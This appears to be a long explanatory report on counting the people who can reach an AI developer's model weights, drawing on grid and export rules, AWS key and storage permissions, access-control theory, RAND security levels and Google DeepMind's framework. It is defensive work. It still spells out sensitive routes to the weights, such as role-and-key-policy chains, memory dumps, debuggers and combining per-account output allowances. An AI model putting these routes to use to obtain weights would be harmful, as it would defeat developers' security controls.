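Utilities that use cloud software have a problem that AI developers will recognise, because the supplier's own employees may be able to obtain and use a utility's information. A practitioner writing on Energy Central, a site for the power industry, heard that some auditors were worried about the new definitions of access and provisioned access, which affect this software. In a later post there, he describes guidance that allows utilities to handle the matter by contract. By his reading, a utility has to show that it has the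 contract term and also get the supplier's records of each time the supplier gave one of its employees access.

A developer could ask the companies that host its models for the same records, which would supply some of the names missing from its own list. A large cloud company might refuse. The records would also cover only people the hosting company had deliberately given access, so the executive in Habryka's scenario would not appear in them beforehand.

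### Export rules and the holders of keys

Under ITAR, the US arms export regulations, using a decryption key or password to give a foreign person access to protected technical data counts as releasing the data, according to the rule text on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which regulates exports of civilian goods with possible military uses, defines *access information* as "information that allows access to encrypted technology or encrypted software in an unencrypted form", such as decryption keys, network access codes and passwords. BIS added the term to its regulations in a June 2016 rule. ITAR's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 CFR 120.55* (2022), is nearly the same, with "technical data" in place of technology and software.

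Whether either set of rules applies to a particular model's weights is a separate legal question. Unlike NERC's definition, this one describes an item, such as a key or password that leads to decrypted weights, so the count is the number of people who hold one. The key custodian counts because they hold a decryption key. The researcher and the on-call engineer count if their passwords lead to decrypted weights. The storage administrator doesn't count because their password opens only an encrypted file, and the technician doesn't because they have no password.

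The arms rules also set a condition on encryption that matters for rented machines. Data counts as encrypted end to end only if it stays encrypted all the way from sender to recipient and "the means of decryption are not provided to any third party". A developer could meet this condition for a stored file by keeping the key to itself, but could not easily meet it for a model in service, when the weights are loaded on a machine in someone else's building.

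The ITAR rule concerns foreign persons, so nationality also matters, although none of the definitions of privilege depends on it. A developer worried about one state's intelligence service might want to record nationality, but using it to estimate an individual's risk would be crude and, in some places, possibly unlawful.

### The five people counted

The table applies each definition to the five people. The totals are for an invented team of 25 researchers, 4 storage administrators, 3 key custodians, 18 on-call engineers and 30 cloud technicians, in which no one has more than one account.

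| Definition | Researcher | Storage administrator | Key custodian | On-call engineer | Cloud technician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged user, by security-relevant functions (SP 800-53) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 25 |
| Privileged access rights, by comparison with typical users (ISO/IEC 27002) | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 25 or 50 |
| Privileged user, by comparison with basic accounts (PCI DSS) | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 25 or 50 |
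| Ability to obtain and use (CIP-004-7) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Depends | 43 or 73 |
| Provisioned access (CIP-004-7) | Yes | No | No | Depends | No | 25 or 43 |
| Holding access information (export rules) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 46 |

The NIST count is 25 administrators, custodians and engineers. The lower count of provisioned access is also 25, but all of them are researchers. Two developers could therefore each publish a figure of 25 while counting people in entirely different jobs.

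The "no" entries for the technician reflect how each body divides up security work. ISO covers technicians in its controls on physical entry, equipment maintenance and suppliers, but not in the part of the standard that produces a list of privileged people. The single "depends" is there because it is unclear whether a technician can get usable weights out of a running machine, which commentators disputed in November.

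### Which definition to borrow

NERC's test, whether a person can obtain and use the information, is the best fit for model weights. It includes both the researcher and the on-call engineer, works when the weights are encrypted, and doesn't depend on what is normal at the company. A developer can also adopt NERC's comparison of the list of authorized people with the list of people who have provisioned access. But the developer should not limit the count to provisioned access, which could leave out the engineers, and should also look for people who have access by accident, since they may be on neither list.

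A count could reasonably start from the NIST definition instead. Administrators can often give other people access, so a list of them shows who could change the count. They are also attractive targets for attackers. The list takes little work to compile, since ISO already recommends recording every privilege an organisation allocates, and a certified developer may have such a record. However, the definition leaves out researchers, who in the invented team make up half of the developer's own staff with some route to the weights.

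Combining the two lists for the invented team gives 50 people besides the technicians. Of these, 43 can obtain and use the weights, and 7 are storage administrators and key custodians who each hold part of what is needed. The 7 belong on a separate line, because adding them to the 43 would overstate how many people can get a usable copy, and leaving them out would omit the people who decide who gets into the folder and who can use the key. The next step is to check the permissions to see whether different people actually hold the two parts.

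## Counting people through storage permissions and encryption keys

Two sets of permissions usually protect stored weights, one for the file and one for the key that decrypts it. A developer can fairly easily count the people listed in each set. It is much harder to find people who aren't listed in either but can edit the permissions or take on the rights of someone who is listed.

### How envelope encryption works

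Cloud storage services commonly use *envelope encryption*, which involves two keys. A *data key* encrypts the file, and a *master key* encrypts the data key. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), documents the steps for its storage service, S3, and its Key Management Service, KMS. A file of model weights would go through the same steps as any other file. When somebody uploads one:

1. S3 asks KMS for a data key.
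2. KMS creates the data key, encrypts a copy of it under the master key, and sends S3 both the plain and the encrypted version.
3. S3 encrypts the file with the plain data key and removes that key from memory as soon as possible.
4. S3 stores the encrypted data key alongside the encrypted file.

When someone asks to download the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS. If that person has permission to use the master key, KMS decrypts the data key and returns it to S3, which decrypts the file and sends it to them.

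Using two keys is practical for a file of several terabytes because KMS handles only the short data key, not the weights. A developer can also switch to a new master key by re-encrypting only the data key. According to AWS, the master keys never leave special hardware unencrypted.

No employee holds a copy of the master key, so *key custody* here means permission to have KMS use it. A researcher could download decrypted weights every day without seeing either key.

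### When a reader also needs the key

Since January 2023, S3 has automatically encrypted every new file, by default with keys that S3 manages. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* explains that, under this default, anyone with permission to read a file can access it just as if it were unencrypted. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it encrypts all its stored weights, even if the encryption doesn't reduce the number of people who can read them.

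Customers can choose a KMS master key instead. If they don't specify one, S3 uses a key that AWS manages. A post on AWS's question-and-answer forum, *cannot access encrypted files from rds in s3 bucket*, reproduces this key's policy, which lets everyone in the customer's AWS account who is authorised to use S3 decrypt files through S3. An AWS account holds a customer's files, keys and staff identities, and a large company may have many. Within that account, the key stops almost nobody who can already read the file. To control who can use the key separately from who can read the file, the developer needs a *customer-managed* key, whose policy it writes itself.

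| Master key | What a person needs to read the file | Count of people who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed by S3 (the default) | Read permission | Everyone with read rights |
| In KMS, managed by AWS | Read permission, from within the same AWS account | Everyone in the account with read rights |
| In KMS, managed by the customer | Read permission and permission to use the key | Everyone with both |

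When weights in S3 are encrypted with a customer-managed key, the download fails for anyone who has read permission but not permission to use the key. If the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them, anyone with read permission can download the encrypted file and look for the key elsewhere.

A developer has to check each file's encryption setting. Changing a folder's default doesn't affect the files already in it, so checkpoints from early in a training run may still have a weaker setting than the finished model. The default also doesn't stop an employee from choosing a different key for a new upload.

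### Three counts of one team

Suppose the invented team of 25 researchers, 4 storage administrators, 3 key custodians and 18 on-call engineers protects its weights with a customer-managed key. The researchers and storage administrators, 29 people in all, can read the folder. The researchers and custodians, 28 people, can use the key. Only the 25 researchers can do both.

The 25 are the people who can "obtain and use" the stored weights, in the words of the power-grid standard. The 29 could read them if somebody made the key's policy too broad, and the 28 could if somebody opened the folder too widely. The two larger figures are therefore useful for judging how much one mistake would widen access.

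Publishing the first two counts would not reveal the third. Since 29 and 28 add up to 57 and the team has 50 employees, at least 7 people must be on both lists, and as many as 28 could be. A reader who knew only the totals could not tell whether a developer carefully separates the two rights or gives both to nearly everyone who has either.

The count of 25 also leaves out the 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of one storage administrator and one key custodian who could together get a usable copy.

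### Whether to count only the people who can use the key

A developer could reasonably ignore the folder and count the 28 people who can use the key, since the encrypted file is useless to everyone else. Storage permissions are easy to get wrong. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* recommends that one team manage the storage and another the keys, so that a mistake by either team alone doesn't expose the data. In the post's example, an application that can read an encrypted file loses access when its role is removed from the key's policy, although its storage permissions have not changed.

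If an engineer copies the weights to a second folder and encrypts the copy under the same master key, people who can read that folder still need permission to use the key.

AWS can log the decryption requests that KMS receives, which lets a developer compare the people allowed to use the key with those who use it. The log entries identify the folder instead of the file if the developer turns on bucket keys, an option that cuts the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 per cent by having S3 contact KMS less often.

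These advantages depend on a narrow key policy, because KMS decrypts for anyone with permission. With the key that AWS manages, that includes everyone in the account who can use S3. KMS also can't detect when someone else is using a researcher's login.

An encryption key doesn't control access to copies that have already been decrypted. Removing a researcher from the key's policy doesn't remove the weights from a machine where the researcher has already loaded them. Some systems release a key only to hardware that can prove what software it is running, which limits where decrypted copies can exist.

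Data keys can cause a similar problem. AWS explains that a program can export a data key from KMS and use it on its own machine. Anyone who keeps the key can later decrypt the same file without calling KMS. Replacing the master key would not prevent this, because the old data key would still decrypt an old copy of the file.

Counting the people who can use the decryption keys is a reasonable way to measure access to stored weights if the developer has written a narrow key policy and checked that it covers every copy, but it is inadequate for the weights as a whole because the keys don't protect weights loaded into memory.

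### Rights that belong to groups, roles and administrators

Policies often list groups and roles instead of people. Anyone who may take on a role named in a key's policy gets that role's rights to the key, according to AWS's *Examining the key policy*. A policy that lists a single role could cover one person or 500. To count them, the developer has to look up who can take on the role, which is recorded separately.

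People can also have access to a key without appearing in its policy. The default policy includes a statement about the whole AWS account. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, this statement gives no individual user or role permission to use the key, but it lets the account's administrators grant that permission through policies attached to people and roles. A developer that counted only the names in the key's policy might therefore count too few people. One answer on AWS's forum, under *why can s3 access the kms key resource under my account*, claims instead that the default policy opens a customer-managed key to everyone in the account. A developer that followed that answer would count far too many.

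According to AWS, a complete list of who can use an encryption key has to cover the key's policy, any *grants* (separate permissions to use the key, which can be temporary) and potentially every policy in the account. If the key's policy also admits another AWS account, that account's administrators can let their own users use the key, so the number of people with access depends partly on decisions the key's owner doesn't make.

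Key administrators are the hardest people to classify. In AWS's default arrangement they can manage the key but can't decrypt anything with it, so a count of key users leaves them out. But AWS warns that they can change the key's policy and give permissions to themselves or others. Their rights can also grow without anyone editing a policy, because AWS defines many of them by pattern, such as every operation whose name begins with "Put", and administrators automatically get any matching operation that AWS adds later.

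For this reason, AWS warns in its post on independent controls against letting the storage administrators also administer the key, since they could then give unauthorised people access to both. Yet the post's demonstration starts with an administrator identity that has broad rights over the whole account, then switches to the storage administrator and the key administrator in turn. That is fine for a demonstration, but a company that worked the same way would have at least one person who could use both roles.

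### A chain of four steps

Suppose that the invented developer has a role called *model operations*, which can read the weights folder and administer the key. This is the combination that AWS advises against. An employee who is not among the 25 researchers could get the weights as follows:

1. The employee belongs to a group called *release support*.
2. Members of release support can take on the model-operations role.
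3. The model-operations role can edit the key's policy.
4. Once edited, the policy lets the role use the key, and the role can already read the folder.

An employee may belong to a group that can use a role that can edit the encryption key's policy. The developer records these three links separately, with the group, with the role and in the key's policy. The employee has no permission to decrypt the weights until somebody edits the policy to grant it. An audit of who can decrypt the weights today would correctly exclude the employee, although the employee could edit the policy and decrypt them a few minutes later.

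If release support has 14 members and 5 of them are researchers already counted, the chain adds 9 people. Suppose 2 other employees administer the whole AWS account and can edit any policy in it. Then 25 + 9 + 2 = 36 people can get the stored weights, 44 per cent more than the 25 who hold both rights directly.

It makes sense to publish the 25 and the 11 separately, because the 11 have to change a policy first, which gives the developer a chance to notice. But leaving out the 11 would be a mistake, because they all have a working access path and so have effective access.

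### Finding everyone with a chain

AWS provides a simulator for testing who can use a key. When a key's policy names a whole AWS account, the procedure in AWS's *Examining IAM policies* is to list every user and role in that account and run a simulation for each one. The simulator reports whether the identity's policies allow the action, explicitly deny it, or do neither.

This is a good test of rights that already exist. But it considers one identity at a time, so it would not connect the model-operations role to the 14 people in release support, or anticipate an edit to the key's policy. To find chains, the developer can export its permissions and search them as a network:

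1. Choose a date and export all users, groups, roles, policies and grants from every AWS account that the folder's or the key's policy mentions.
2. List every copy of the weights, with its folder and its master key.
3. For each copy, draw an arrow to "read the file" from every identity that can do so or can edit the policies that decide who can. Do the same for "use the key".
4. Draw an arrow from one identity to another if the first belongs to the second, can take it on, or can change who belongs to it or can take it on.
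5. Start at "use the key" and mark every identity with an arrow leading there, then every identity with an arrow leading to one of those, until there is nothing new to mark. Repeat from "read the file", using a different mark.
6. List the people who have both marks, and match user accounts to names so that nobody counts twice.

In the invented case, starting from "use the key", the first round marks the researchers, the custodians, the model-operations role and the 2 account administrators. The second round adds release support, and the third adds the 14 members of release support. The search from "read the file" gives the same result, except that it marks the storage administrators instead of the custodians. The 25 researchers, the 9 additional members of release support and the 2 account administrators have both marks, while the 4 storage administrators and 3 custodians have one mark each.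 A computer needs to follow each arrow only once per starting point, so the search is fast even for a large company.

The resulting list still needs two manual checks. First, the search ignores explicit denials, which override any permission in AWS. The developer can remove anyone a denial blocks, unless that person can also edit the denial. Second, according to the forum answer about S3 and KMS, S3 calls KMS to decrypt a file under the identity that requested it. Someone who can read the folder in one role and use the key in another may therefore be unable to download the weights in either role. Such people belong on a separate list, because they might still be able to combine the two rights if the developer encrypted the file before uploading it.

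A developer can shorten the search by simplifying its policies. According to AWS's *KMS key access and permissions*, if the key's policy alone controls access within one account, that single document contains the full scope of access. AWS's *How can I prevent IAM policies from allowing a user or role* gives a version of the default policy that stops administrators from granting access to the key through other policies but keeps access for the account's root user, which nobody can delete. The developer still has to look up who can assume the roles listed in the key's policy and count anyone who can log in as the root user.

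Removing the root user from a key's policy is risky. If the policy gives only one user access and someone deletes that user, the customer has to ask AWS support to restore access. This suggests that AWS has some way to restore control over a customer's key, which counting only the developer's own staff would leave out.

### Whether a count can be complete

Computer scientists have studied this problem since around 1970, when Butler Lampson described permissions as an *access matrix*. The matrix is a table with a row for each person or program, a column for each thing they might want to use, and the rights in the cells. Part of the invented developer's matrix looks like this:

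| | Weights file | Master key | Key policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Read | Use | – |
| Storage administrator | Read | – | – |
| Key custodian | – | Use | Edit |
| Model operations | Read | – | Edit |

The table shows what each role can do now, but not what it could eventually do. The model-operations role, for example, has no right to use the key, but it can edit the key's policy to give itself that right. In a real system, the rules for changing the table also let people add rows and columns by creating accounts and files.

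In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in operating systems* that no single procedure can determine, for every such table and every set of rules for changing it, whether a given person could ever acquire a given right. The result holds even under weak assumptions about the rules, but procedures do exist for some restricted sets of rules.

The proof shows that permission rules can imitate a computer program, an approach that Rothstein (2005) outlines in the lecture slides *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*. The cells of the table serve as the program's memory, and each change to the table carries out one step of the program. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the rules so that a particular right leaks only if the program reaches its final state. A procedure that could predict every leak could therefore tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Alan Turing showed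 in the 1930s that no procedure can do this, so no procedure can predict every leak.

Decades later, Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, reported two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in a proof about how hard the problem is when each rule makes only one change. The other concerned a second version of the question, which they proved undecidable with a corrected argument. The main result survives, but the errors led them to ask whether the 1976 definition of safety was meaningful. Their doubt is relevant to headcounts because at most companies an administrator can give access to anyone, so a count of everyone who might ever get the weights would include the entire staff. It is more useful to count the people who could get them without a willing administrator's help.

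Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, instead restricted the rules. They warned that even simple permissions can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments about security often overlook. Their system, which became known as the *take-grant model*, represents people, programs and files as points in a network, with labelled arrows for rights. Someone with the *take* right over a point can acquire any right that point has. Someone with the *grant* right over a point can give it any right they have. People can also create new points and remove rights. Under these rules, the time needed to determine whether someone can acquire a right grows in proportion to the size of the network, even if people can create unlimited new points.

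The search for chains resembles the take-grant model, since taking on a role is much like taking its rights, but cloud permissions don't fit the model exactly. In the model, people can grant only rights they already have, while AWS key administrators can grant a right to decrypt that they lack. The model also can't limit which of their rights people pass on, and it has no equivalent of AWS's explicit denials. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a Purdue doctoral thesis, concluded that the model could still find security flaws in existing systems once suitably extended.

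A company can still count the people with access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that no single procedure works for every possible set of rules, but a particular company's rules may be simple enough to analyse. Their theorem is also about which rights people could eventually gain, whereas a count can describe a single date. The invented developer can check the permissions in force on 1 October to establish that 25 people had both rights that day.

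A search of the exported permissions can also set an upper limit on the number of people who could have given themselves access. For this, the search has to ignore all denials and treat every right to edit or create a policy as if the holder had already used it. The resulting list may include people whom a denial would stop, but it should include everyone who could get the weights on their own through permissions in the export. If the limit is 36, the developer has a good answer without having to predict every future change to its policies.

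A developer that calls a count of 25 "complete" is therefore probably overstating it unless it has also looked for people who can edit the policies. Even the count of 36 is complete only for the stored copies and AWS accounts searched, and it leaves out the 18 on-call engineers, who can reach the loaded weights.

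## Counting people who can run code on machines holding the weights

Adding the 18 on-call engineers to the 36 people who could get the invented developer's stored weights brings the count to 54. The engineers can reach the loaded weights through their administrator rights. Researchers may also be able to reach them, because someone without permission to open the weights folder may still be able to submit a program that runs on a machine where the weights are loaded.

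### What happens to permissions when a model loads

A model can't answer a prompt or continue its training until a program has loaded it:

1. An employee or an automated system starts the program on a group of machines.
2. The program logs in to the storage service, usually with a service account.
3. The storage service checks the service account's permissions, and the program receives the decrypted weights.
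4. The program copies the weights into the accelerators' memory and keeps them there until it stops.

The storage service checks the service account's permissions, and only when the program requests the file. After that, the weights are ordinary data inside the program. Training and research software has to read and change them constantly, so it generally lets any part of the program do so. A researcher who writes part of the program can therefore read the weights without being listed in the folder's permissions or the key's policy. The search for chains would find this researcher only if it included an arrow to the service account from everyone who can start programs under it.

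It is less certain that someone can read the weights if their program only shares a machine with the model. Operating systems normally stop programs from reading each other's memory, but they make exceptions for debugging. Depending on the settings, a program may be able to read the memory of others running under the same account. An administrator can usually read any program's memory unless special hardware prevents this. For SL3, RAND recommended that machines storing weights not run less secure applications, which would remove most of the uncertain cases.

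A large model is spread across several machines, so the administrator of a single machine has access to only part of the weights. This rarely affects a count, because administrator rights usually cover a whole group of machines. Part of the weights may also be worth stealing, since many models consist partly of specialised sections called experts, and RAND warned that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

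### Which research needs code beside the weights

Much of the work at an AI developer requires only an API. Testers who look for dangerous answers, product teams and people who write training examples all send prompts and read replies. Four kinds of technical work are harder to do through an API, though some of that work requires less access than researchers usually have.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on narrower data. It changes the weights, but the person doing it may only need to choose the data and the settings. Developers already let customers fine-tune models through a public API without giving them the weights. Researchers who invent new training methods need more freedom, and RAND proposed giving it to them through two functions. The first takes an input in numerical form and returns the result from the model's final layer. The researcher's own program then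 calculates the error in that result and the directions of change that would reduce it, called gradients. The second function takes these gradients, carries them backwards through the model and returns the gradients for the input. Researchers can then try new ways to measure error, which is much of the work of inventing training methods, while the weights stay inside the service.

*Interpretability* research studies a model's internal workings. Much of it relies on activations, the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer. A restricted interface could compute these on the machines that hold the weights and return only a summary. Other projects examine the weights directly, and even in its plans for SL5, RAND expected some types of interpretability research to need direct access. RAND also noted that popular interpretability and debugging software gives users the full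 weights, so to restrict access, a developer would have to replace or adapt tools researchers already use.

*Debugging* is probably the hardest to restrict. When a training run starts producing nonsense, an engineer has to find the calculation that went wrong without knowing in advance which numbers to look at. A list of approved functions helps little if nobody foresaw the fault.

*Performance work* means making the model run faster or on fewer chips. Engineers have to run their own code on the same kind of accelerator, but they can do much of the work on a dummy model filled with random numbers, because speed depends mostly on the size and arrangement of the weights. Some methods need the real weights. For example, rounding each weight to fewer digits makes a model smaller, but engineers can only judge the result by checking how much worse its answers become.

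A developer that wants to reduce the number of people who can run code on machines holding the weights could start by removing that access from performance engineers and from researchers who use standard fine-tuning methods, since they would lose the least.

### Deciding at what point a person counts

The table lists five levels of ability. The *scheduler* is the system that decides which jobs run on which machines, starts them, and gives each job the identity it logs in with.

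| Ability | What the person can do | Count? |
|---|---|---|
| Query through an API | Send prompts and receive answers | No |
| Run approved jobs through a restricted interface | Choose inputs and settings for functions the developer has reviewed | On a separate line |
| Submit their own code in a job that loads the weights | Read the weights from inside the job | Yes |
| Administer the machines | Read programs' memory and change the machine's settings | Yes |
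| Control the scheduler | Start or change jobs on many machines | Yes, if they can change a job's code or identity |

The argument for counting people who can only send queries is weak. A model's answers carry a little information about its weights, and RAND recommended limiting the rate of queries from each login for this reason, but it estimated that extracting all the weights would probably take months even at 100 tokens a second. Counting everyone who can send a query would also include the model's customers, giving a number the developer could not usefully reduce.

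It is harder to decide whether to count people who use a restricted interface. Excluding them gives developers a reason to build such interfaces, but it is hard to tell whether an interface prevents copying. RAND pointed out that a function returning one weight at a time looks harmless, but someone could call it until it had returned them all. Even a function that reports only the model's error can reveal the weights if researchers can define the error however they like. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a person could learn from many calls, not just one.

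Suppose that a second invented developer has 300 researchers who can only run approved jobs through an interface. Another 70 people can submit their own code, 25 administer the machines, and 8 control the scheduler, 5 of whom are also administrators. The count is 70 + 25 + 8 − 5 = 98 if the interface is sound and 398 if it leaks. The developer should publish the 300 alongside the 98 so that readers can see how much the count depends on the interface, and say whether anyone independent has tried to extract weights through it. For SL3, RAND recommended continuous testing by people who try to break in, with special attention to the interface.

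The count should include the 70 people who submit their own code. The developer might object that it chose them, logs their jobs, and has no reason to think any of them has looked at the weights. Those facts affect how likely a theft is, but not what the 70 can do, and an attacker who took over one of their accounts could do the same. If a colleague has to approve their code before it runs, the 70 can't act alone and belong on the line for people who need help.

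Administrators may have an easier route to the weights than the researchers do, and may also be able to switch off or alter the records that would show a theft. For SL4, RAND therefore recommended hardware that makes the monitoring logs impossible to edit. The power-grid rules on provisioned access might still exclude administrators, because their job is to keep machines running and they may never have asked for access to a model.

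People who control the scheduler are easy to miss, because they may have no login on any machine that holds weights. They can still use a job to read the weights if they can start one under the identity that loads the model, or change the code in somebody else's job. Operators who can only reorder the queue cannot do this and don't belong in the count.

Anyone who can change a restricted interface's code also counts as having access, even if they only use its approved functions. RAND classed editing that code as a sensitive interaction, alongside access to the weights, and recommended that at least two people approve each change. Outside programmers write many of the libraries that run beside the weights, and in theory any of them could introduce malicious code. Counting them all would add thousands of names, so a developer does better to treat them as a software supply chain risk. RAND recommended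 that any program with access to weights use as little outside code as possible.

### RAND's limits on numbers

RAND sets numerical limits on access only from SL3 upwards. At SL2, it treats code that can access the weights as sensitive and restricts it to relevant employees, but these include "the full relevant development team". Researchers may also copy the weights to other servers, as long as the same protections apply there or the company regularly searches for copies that break the rules. A developer could therefore meet SL2 with several hundred people able to run code on machines holding the weights.

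At SL3, even authorised users may not read any copy of the weights directly unless they are on an isolated network. Every interface to every copy has to meet one of three conditions, or an equivalent that the security team approves:

- The interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and judged difficult to use for extracting the weights.
- Users can run any code they like, but the system strictly limits how much data comes out.
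- Users can run any code and see unlimited output, but only on a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out storage devices.

RAND suggested allowing at most 100 people to run any code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to copy the weights. It set no limit for the reviewed functions, but only trusted researchers could use the ones for fine-tuning. A developer that reached all three limits would have between 100 and 170 people in total, depending on how much the groups overlap. That is well above the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts wanted. The number of people who can copy the weights can't be worked out from the total alone.

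RAND offered the benchmark containing these three limits as a starting point for security teams to adapt. Its experts disagreed about the details of SL3, with some wanting it slightly stricter and others slightly looser, so a developer with 110 people running output-limited code doesn't necessarily have poor security. The limits are more useful as an example of how to count people by what they can do with the weights.

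At SL4, the equipment between the weights and the outside world would be too simple to run arbitrary code, and would only let people use the model or, if necessary, train it. At SL5, weights in production would sit inside tamper-proof devices that don't exist yet, and training and some research would take place on completely isolated networks. In effect, nobody could read the weights of a model in production, though the researchers on the isolated networks would still count as having access.

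### Google DeepMind's graded levels

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, graded security partly by who had "unilateral access" to "raw model representations". It did not define the second phrase, which presumably means the weights themselves rather than a model's answers.

| Level | Who can reach the raw model | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
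| 0: Status quo | Whoever the usual access controls allow | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | A limited group for the most valuable models, with development models kept apart from production models | Level 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | The core research team alone, plus exceptions for business needs | Levels 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers with unilateral access, but only from hardened workstations with extra logging | Level 4 |
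| 4: Advanced protection | Generally nobody, even with a colleague's involvement | Level 5 |

Suppose a company has 200 people who can each load the raw model alone, 30 of whom are the core research team. Moving to level 2 would cut the 200 to 30, plus any exceptions. Moving from level 2 to level 3 could leave the count unchanged but would make the 30 accounts much harder to take over. Level 4 would bring the count close to zero. A headcount would therefore show most of the difference between these levels, but not the benefit of level 3.

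The grading depends on whether people can act alone, the ability that matters most for insider risk. It also applies to anyone who can reach the raw model, whatever their job. But Google DeepMind never specified the size of the core research team, and it allowed exceptions. At level 2 it planned to change its machine-learning platforms and tools, but it did not say whether administrators of the underlying machines would lose access too.

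Google DeepMind's comparison of its levels with RAND's is also less exact than it looks. It is based on RAND's 2023 interim paper. In the final report, SL3 does not let authorised users read the weights directly outside an isolated network. Google DeepMind's levels 1 to 3 all let some developers access the raw model on their own, so on this point even its level 3 appears weaker than RAND's SL3.

Google DeepMind had also not yet decided which level to apply to which models, and planned to put the framework into effect by early 2025. In February 2025, version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) replaced the graded levels with a recommended RAND security level for each dangerous capability a model might acquire. It recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help people with few resources to cause mass casualties, or that could make cyberattacks much cheaper; SL3 for models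 that substantially speed up AI development; and SL4 for models that fully automate it.

In recommending SL2 for mass-casualty weapons, Google DeepMind reasoned that people with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal weights. It also said it was adopting RAND's security principles, not the concrete measures. Those measures include the limits of 100, 50 and 20 people, so the limits would not have bound Google DeepMind even for a model that needed SL3. RAND set no such limits at SL2 and did not design that level to stop insiders. The grading in the 2024 framework at least gave readers a reason to ask how many people had unilateral access, but the 2025 version dropped it.

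Version 3.1 restored some attention to insiders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance organisation, describes a new standard called Security Level 2+ for models with dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. The standard builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, including background checks for people with sensitive access, a team dedicated to insider risk, and tests that simulate well-funded attackers. None of these examples limits how many people can run code on machines holding the weights. The researcher welcomed the stronger standard but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

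Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can accept a model's security as adequate even if it falls short of the recommended level, for example if it matches or exceeds the protection of other models with similar capabilities. If every developer let 500 people run code on machines holding the weights, this clause would give Google DeepMind little reason to restrict access further.

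### Serving fleets

Research clusters usually hold a few copies of a model's weights, while a serving fleet can hold thousands. The people who keep the fleet running are mostly on-call engineers, who respond to failures at any hour. Two common methods they use to investigate faults can expose the weights.

A debugging tool can attach to a running program and show what is in its memory. If that program is running the model, its memory contains the weights. Anyone who can attach such a tool belongs in the count, including people without full administrator rights.

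Weights can also end up in a memory dump, a file that the operating system can save when a program crashes so that engineers can find out why. An ordinary dump covers the machine's main memory and not the accelerators' memory, but weights usually pass through main memory while a model loads, so a dump may contain some or all of the weights held on that machine. Dumps often go to a general error-report folder that many engineers can open and that the weights' encryption key does not protect. Anyone counting access needs to find out where the dumps go and who can read them. The developer can avoid the problem by turning dumps off for programs that hold weights, or by storing the dumps under the same permissions as the weights.

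The size of the on-call group depends more on the variety of machines than on their number. Suppose a rota needs 8 engineers, each on call one week in eight. One rota can look after 1,000 identical machines, and with good software perhaps 10,000. But a developer that serves its model from three cloud companies, each with its own tools, may need three rotas, or 24 engineers. A separate training cluster brings the total to four rotas and 32 engineers. New sites that need local staff and new types of accelerator that need specialists can also add to the number.

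Splitting the fleet in this way limits each engineer to one site, but a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights. RAND warned that attackers can steal weights from a less secure copy however well the developer protects the others. The count for a model therefore has to include everyone who can reach any copy, which here means all 32 engineers, even if no two rotas share a machine.

A developer can reduce this number without cutting engineers by giving them tools for particular repairs. Most faults only require an on-call engineer to restart a machine, send its traffic elsewhere or read its error log, which a tool can do without giving the engineer a login. The count then excludes engineers who only use the tool but still includes the smaller group who can change it. For faults that need a closer look, the tool could stop the model and clear the machine's memory before letting an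 engineer log in, though that won't help if the fault appears only when the model is running.

Such rules make some outages last longer. Under SL5, RAND's highest security level, staff would never breach a security policy to fix a problem, even with the whole system down. Few commercial developers are likely to accept that for a product with millions of users, so a realistic count will usually include a few engineers who can still log in to the machines.

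### Whether limits on outgoing data should lower the count

A person who can read the weights on a developer's machine still has to get a copy out, and limits on outgoing data make that slow and easy to notice. On this view, many of the 98 people at the second invented developer don't have meaningful access, because they couldn't get a copy out.

RAND suggested limits on how much data could leave machines holding the weights. At SL3, a system that lets people run any code on those machines might release less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, and one server might release 400 kilobytes an hour. Each approved researcher could also have a monthly allowance of one gigabyte. At SL4, the hardware would limit all outgoing connections from each protected group of machines to a total of perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. People can often compress a model into a much smaller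 usable copy, so RAND advised treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

For a model of one terabyte, these limits would give the following times to move the weights out.

| Limit | Full terabyte | Assuming a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour from one server | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1 per cent a year in total | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5 per cent a year in total | 20 years | 2 years |
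| One researcher's allowance of 1 gigabyte a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 researchers' allowances combined | 20 months | 2 months |

In RAND's example, 50 accounts receive the monthly allowance. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model and sixty times the suggested total limit of 1 per cent. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker could take over several accounts and combine their allowances. A limit for each person therefore protects the weights less as the number of people grows, so it can't replace a headcount. A single limit shared by everybody doesn't have this weakness.

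RAND reported a "heated debate" among its experts about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. RAND's figures offer some support for the first view. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits per second, and a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour is almost nine times that. A researcher who only reads results would never notice the limit, but one who needs to move millions of activations to another machine would reach it almost immediately.

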